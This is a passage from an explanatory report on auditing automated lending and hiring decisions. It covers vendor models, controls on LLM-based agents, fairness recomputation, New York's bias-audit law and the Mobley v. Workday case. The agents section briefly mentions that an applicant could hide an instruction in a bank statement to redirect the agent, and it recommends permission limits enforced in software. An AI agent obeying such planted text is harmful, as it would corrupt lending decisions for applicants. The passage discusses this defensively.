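With random approvals, the lender would approve 113 people a month whom it would otherwise refuse, and about 73 would default. At the earlier figures of $1,000 earned and $4,000 lost, this costs around $250,000 a month, or 5.5% of the profit on its loans. Smaller loans would reduce the cost, though people may repay $2,000 more reliably than $10,000, which would bias the estimate. The lender might also run the sample for only one year in three. A manager looking only at financial consequences would probably cancel this control first, and the lender would then have no direct evidence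 of whether the people it refuses would repay.

### Models bought from a supplier

A lender that buys its model is still responsible for what the model does, but may never see the code or the training data. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to SR 26-2, describes sound practice as understanding the design, development data and performance of a vendor's model, monitoring its results, and documenting any adjustments. CRA considers this perhaps the most consequential part of the guidance, and a high bar for small banks with little influence over a large vendor. It suggests that these banks pool their validation work. The problem is real, although CRA sells help with it.

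A lender can learn a lot about a supplier's model without seeing its code. It can run its own past applications through the model and compare error rates across groups, using loans whose outcomes it knows. It can change one field at a time in test applications to see what moves the score. It can also build a simple scorecard as a benchmark. Suppose the two models disagree about 5% of applicants in group A and 12%, or 240 applicants, in group B. The higher rate is a reason to start with the 240 files from group B and ask the supplier about them, though it doesn't show which model is wrong.

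The contract should give the lender notice of changes, prompt reports of faults, the right to pause the model and run these tests, and access to records after the contract ends. Suppliers may refuse some of these terms. If a supplier won't let the lender test for differences between groups, the lender should treat the model as having failed its release conditions.

Compensation clauses provide less protection than they seem to. The American Banker article reports that vendors cap their liability at 12 months of fees. At $1 per application, this lender's cap would be $120,000. The zero-income fault cost refused applicants about $230,000 in extra interest in two months, not counting the lender's own costs.

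Regulators are still revising their advice on suppliers. The OCC proposed new guidance on third-party risk on September 11, 2026, and extended the comment period in November.

### Agents built on language models

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, using tools such as email or a database. The American Banker article cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

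Suppose the lender has an agent prepare applications. It reads bank statements, asks applicants for missing documents and enters their incomes before the credit model decides. SR 26-2 excludes the agent but covers the credit model, and it names the quality of a model's inputs as a source of risk. A bank that follows the guidance would therefore still have to consider any mistakes by the agent that affect the income entered into the model.

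The OCC's framework for examiners (OCC 2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure and the agent's freedom to act, rather than to its technical sophistication. By this standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's summary lists what a bank might write down before it deploys an agent, including who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what it may do, and when a person must step in. The lender's record could look like this.

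| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read a statement the applicant has sent | Allowed |
| Ask for a document on an approved list | Allowed, with a copy kept |
| Change an income already on record | Only after a person approves |
| Refuse an application or change a business rule | Never |

The lender should enforce these limits in the software that connects the agent to the lender's systems, so that the agent has no way to change a recorded income, for example. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker, because the agent may misread it or an applicant may hide a contrary instruction in the text of a bank statement.

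Errors also build up along a chain of steps. If an agent completes each of five steps correctly 98% of the time, and nothing corrects its mistakes, it completes all five correctly only about 90% of the time. That would leave an error in about 960 of the 10,000 applications each month. People can't check every step, so the lender should have them check the income figure, because a mistake there would change the decision. The lender should also log every action the agent takes, with the version of the language model behind it, and name one person who is responsible for the agent's results.

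When measuring fairness, the lender should also count everyone who starts an application, and compare how often the agent asks each group for extra documents. Suppose the agent asks 10% of applicants in group A and 25% in group B, and a fifth of those it asks give up. The lender loses 160 applicants from group A, or 2%, and 100 from group B, or 5%, without refusing any of them. If it counts only completed applications, and those who give up are typical of their groups, the selection-rate ratio stays at 0.96.

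## Auditing whether the controls work

A control can operate every month without changing anything. The lender's rules, for example, require the compliance officer to check 200 refusal letters a month. An auditor can confirm that this control exists by reading the rules, and that it operates by finding a year of completed checks. To learn whether it changes outcomes, she has to find out whether applicants whose letters failed the check got corrected ones, and whether the same errors came back the next month.

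| Risk | The control exists | It operates | It changes outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | The lender has written limits for gaps between groups | An analyst calculates the gaps every month | Someone investigates a breach and the gap narrows |
| Decisions nobody can account for | The lender has a procedure for checking letters | Staff check 200 letters a month | Applicants get accurate reasons and can correct mistakes |
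| Review in name only | Reviewers have instructions and authority | Reviewers record a reason for each decision | People the model wrongly refused get loans |

### Recomputing the fairness figures

The auditor should calculate the fairness figures herself from the raw decisions, after checking that they are complete. Suppose the lender's monthly report covers 10,000 applications, but the website's records show 10,450. A business rule refused the missing 450 people, 200 in group A and 250 in group B, because of a recent bankruptcy before the model ran. Including them lowers the selection rate from 78% to 76.1% for group A and from 75% to 66.7% for group B. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's falls from 0.96 to 0.88, below the lender's limit of 0.90, even though the analyst's arithmetic was correct.

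She should also report each group's rate as well as the gap between them. A lender that approved 90% of good payers in group A and 84% in group B could close the gap by approving 84% in both. That would wrongly refuse 384 more people a month in group A and help nobody in group B. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found this pattern, known as levelling down, in tests on US census data. Giving groups separate cut-offs to equalise their error rates lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both across the population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex.

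Tomar also shows why an audit needs a baseline. The simulated audits compared several ways of making a model fairer and recommended one. Hiding people's race and sex from the fairness methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete data and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, an auditor who published only the 37.3% would have blamed missing data for what may have been ordinary noise. The lender's auditor could repeat her own calculation on random subsets of the decisions and publish how much the result varies.

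### Testing the explanations and the reviewers

To test the explanations, the auditor can take 60 letters that the compliance officer has already passed and recalculate the reasons from the stored model and data. If all 60 are right, the error rate among passed letters could still be nearly 5%. If three are wrong, the officer is doing the check but it isn't reliably catching errors, and the auditor should look at how it is done. An officer who only compares each letter with the reason stored in the system will pass every letter, even if the software that generates the reasons is broken.

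She can also change one fact in a recorded application, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this kind of test to single hiring decisions. It warns that the protected characteristics used in the audit must never reach the system that scores people. A changed decision is strong evidence of a problem, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence of fairness, because the model may still rely on a proxy such as a postcode.

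The auditor should test the reviewers by planting errors of kinds the lender hasn't used in its monthly tests. Suppose the reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the lender's tests but only 14 of the auditor's 40. If their true catch rate were 60%, they would do this badly only about 0.1% of the time. They have probably learned to recognise the lender's test files. If they catch 35% of errors and still overturn 10% of correct decisions, the break-even error rate rises from 14% to 22%. Review would still help in the referral queue, where half the refusals are wrong, but not in a queue where a fifth are.

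Finally, she should check whether the overrides lead to offers. At the catch rate the lender reports, its 600 referrals should produce about 210 approvals a month. If only 170 of those applicants receive an offer, a business rule may be refusing the other 40 again after the reviewer has approved them.

### What New York City's bias audits measure

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Under Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

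The auditor calculates each group's selection-rate ratio, which the law calls an impact ratio. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares how often each group gets a high score. The groups are based on sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, so an audit can reveal, for example, a problem that affects only Black women.

The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't test the reasons given to candidates or whether recruiters correct the tool's mistakes. It also ignores whether rejected candidates could have done the job, so it can miss large differences between groups in how often the tool rejects qualified people. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained one income-prediction model to select men and women at nearly equal rates. An audit of selection rates would have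 found a gap of only 0.4 percentage points, but the gap in true positive rates was 32 points.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and still comply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also exclude some historical data if they disclose the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability among the problems they met while building software for these audits.

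Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, to avoid drawing conclusions from tiny samples. But the larger the applicant pool, the more people this can leave out. With 200,000 applicants, an audit could omit a group of 3,900, even though auditors could have measured its selection rate to within 1.6 percentage points. A cutoff based on the number of people in the group would make more sense.

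### How employers decide whether the law covers them

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. According to DLA Piper, a tool meets this test under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and gives an interview and a work sample 30% each. It needs an audit, but it wouldn't if it lowered the score's weight to 33% and raised the interview's to 34% and the work sample's to 33%, even though the software and its scores would be the same. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets the test, and outsiders rarely see the weights.

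*Null Compliance*, a Cornell-led study (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), tried to measure how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs didn't count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing audit was required. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. The sample was also largely made up of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent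 other employers in the city.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest one reason is that a poor ratio could help someone sue the employer, and a lawsuit could cost more than the city's fines.

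Selective publication could easily produce such a pattern. Suppose 40 out of 100 tools have a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish 90% of the good reports but only 5% of the bad ones. The public would see 54 good reports and two bad ones. Nobody knows the real proportions, so we can't tell from the published ratios how fair hiring tools in New York are, or whether the law has achieved its purpose of reducing discrimination.

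### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. DLA Piper reports that when the auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

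The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. The city hasn't ruled on them, but the gap suggests that the department's review was a control that detected little. The department had a written workbook for investigations and access to technical experts at another city agency, but used neither for these decisions.

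The department took its 32 companies from lists of employers that had published bias audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. So its review could find flawed audits but not employers that should have published an audit and hadn't. A lender would make the same mistake if it tested its appeals process by reading only the appeals that reached the staff responsible for them.

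The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the city agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. The city promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. These steps were the most likely to reveal employers who publish nothing. Washington Legal Foundation still advises employers not to assume that little visible enforcement means low risk. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how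 such tools affect employees.

### Who holds the evidence in Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, but most of them lease their tools from suppliers that hold the model and its training data. This division can make it hard to prove what a tool did, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them based on race, age and disability, though no court has found that it did.

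The case depends partly on whether a supplier can be responsible for decisions made in its customers' names. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent if they had delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the allegations are true.

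Workday responds that it sells software and the employers make the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of November 10, 2026, in which Workday says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. The applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If Workday is right about this, a rejection alone doesn't show that the software contributed to it. However, the same pattern could appear if the software discriminated at the 112 employers and the others rejected people for different reasons, so an investigator would need to compare rejection rates by group.

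The applicants have had trouble getting the data for that comparison. On May 29, 2026, a judge refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant records. Workday's contract gives customers ownership of their data, so the judge found that Workday didn't control it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some customers had meanwhile told the applicants to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday now argues that the applicants' expert did not analyse age at all, because the data the applicants obtained don't include it.

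The judge also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice, so the tests were privileged. Workday's public "AI Fact Sheet" mentions that the company tests for bias, but the judge held that this didn't waive the privilege. A customer can therefore learn that Workday tests for bias without learning whether the testing works. The applicants did win access to Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce, because the company uses the same tools on its own candidates.

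In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a group case, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On March 9, 2027, Judge Rita Lin will hear arguments on whether that group should continue and whether to certify nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. The hearing is about whether people can sue together, so a win for the applicants wouldn't establish discrimination.

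A lender that buys its model can avoid some audit problems if its contract requires the supplier to provide records for each applicant, in a form that an auditor can match with group data. The lender should also give the auditor its own configuration log, because the supplier's tests may have used a different cut-off from the lender's. If lawyers run some bias tests in confidence, the lender still needs ordinary monitoring it is willing to show an auditor.

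### What an auditor can learn from queries alone

An outside auditor who can't see a model's code or records may still be able to test it by sending it applications and checking the answers. Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed a method that does this with as few queries as possible. Like the betting test described earlier, it updates the evidence after every answer and stops when the evidence is strong enough.

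The auditor first sets a tolerance, such as a gap of five percentage points in approval rates. After each answer, she calculates

evidence ratio = (likelihood of the answers if the gap exceeds 5 points) / (likelihood of the answers if it doesn't),

using the best-fitting pair of approval rates for each case. If the ratio reaches 16, she reports a violation. If it falls to about 0.21, she reports compliance. If neither happens before she runs out of queries, the audit is inconclusive.

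For example, suppose group A's selection rate is 78% and group B's has fallen to 60%. If the answers match these rates exactly, the ratio is about 7 after 100 applications from each group and passes 16 after about 140 from each. That is about 280 extra applications in total, which the lender would hardly notice.

Smaller gaps take far longer to confirm. Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested the method on models that predict high incomes, with a limit of 4,000 queries and 20 runs for each model.

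| Gap between men and women | Size of gap | Average queries | Runs with the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% |
| Selection rates | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% |
| True positive rates | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% |

The other runs in the table were inconclusive, and none wrongly cleared a model. An auditor should therefore never report an inconclusive result as a pass. An ordinary test using all 3,362 available cases gave the right result every time for the 7.5-point gap, so running more queries can be worthwhile when a result is close to the limit.

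Letting the auditor see the model's raw scores instead of only yes or no sometimes helps. It reduced the average number of queries needed to test for the 9.2-point gap to 708, but made little difference to the test of the 7.5-point gap in true positive rates. The stopping points are rules of thumb that don't guarantee a particular error rate, and the study covered only two groups and small models trained on standard research data.

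The auditor also needs realistic applications. To compare true positive rates, she needs past cases with known outcomes, including the lender's random approvals. If all her test applications have complete incomes, she will miss the fault that turned blank incomes into zeros. Queries to the model bypass the reviewers, the refusal letters and perhaps the business rules. A supplier could connect the auditor to a different version of the model from the one its customers use, so she should compare some of the outputs she gets with real decisions from the same day.

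### Internal and independent auditors

Internal auditors can run every test in this section every quarter, including reading the raw decisions, rebuilding letters and planting errors in the reviewers' queue. But because they work for the organisation whose mistakes they report, outsiders have little reason to trust a favourable result.

Independent auditors are more credible but often have less access to information. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists the obstacles they face, including restricted access to data, disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and uncertainty about which fairness measure to use. They also depend on fees from the organizations they audit. In New York, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and can withhold the report with little risk that anyone will notice. Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee honesty. Wright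 and colleagues cite research on pollution control that found false data from both companies and third-party auditors.

The lender should use both internal and outside auditors. Internal audit can run the full tests each quarter, and an outside auditor can repeat a sample of her own choosing once a year. The board should hire her for a fixed term of several years, so that the model's owner can't drop her after an unwelcome finding. The board and the auditor should agree on what she will publish before anyone knows the results, and her report should list every control she was unable to test.

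If a reviewer repeats 20 of the 100 tests that internal audit passed during the year and disagrees with four, perhaps 20 of the 100 passes are wrong. The lender would then need to redo the other 80 tests, because it can't tell which of those passes to trust.
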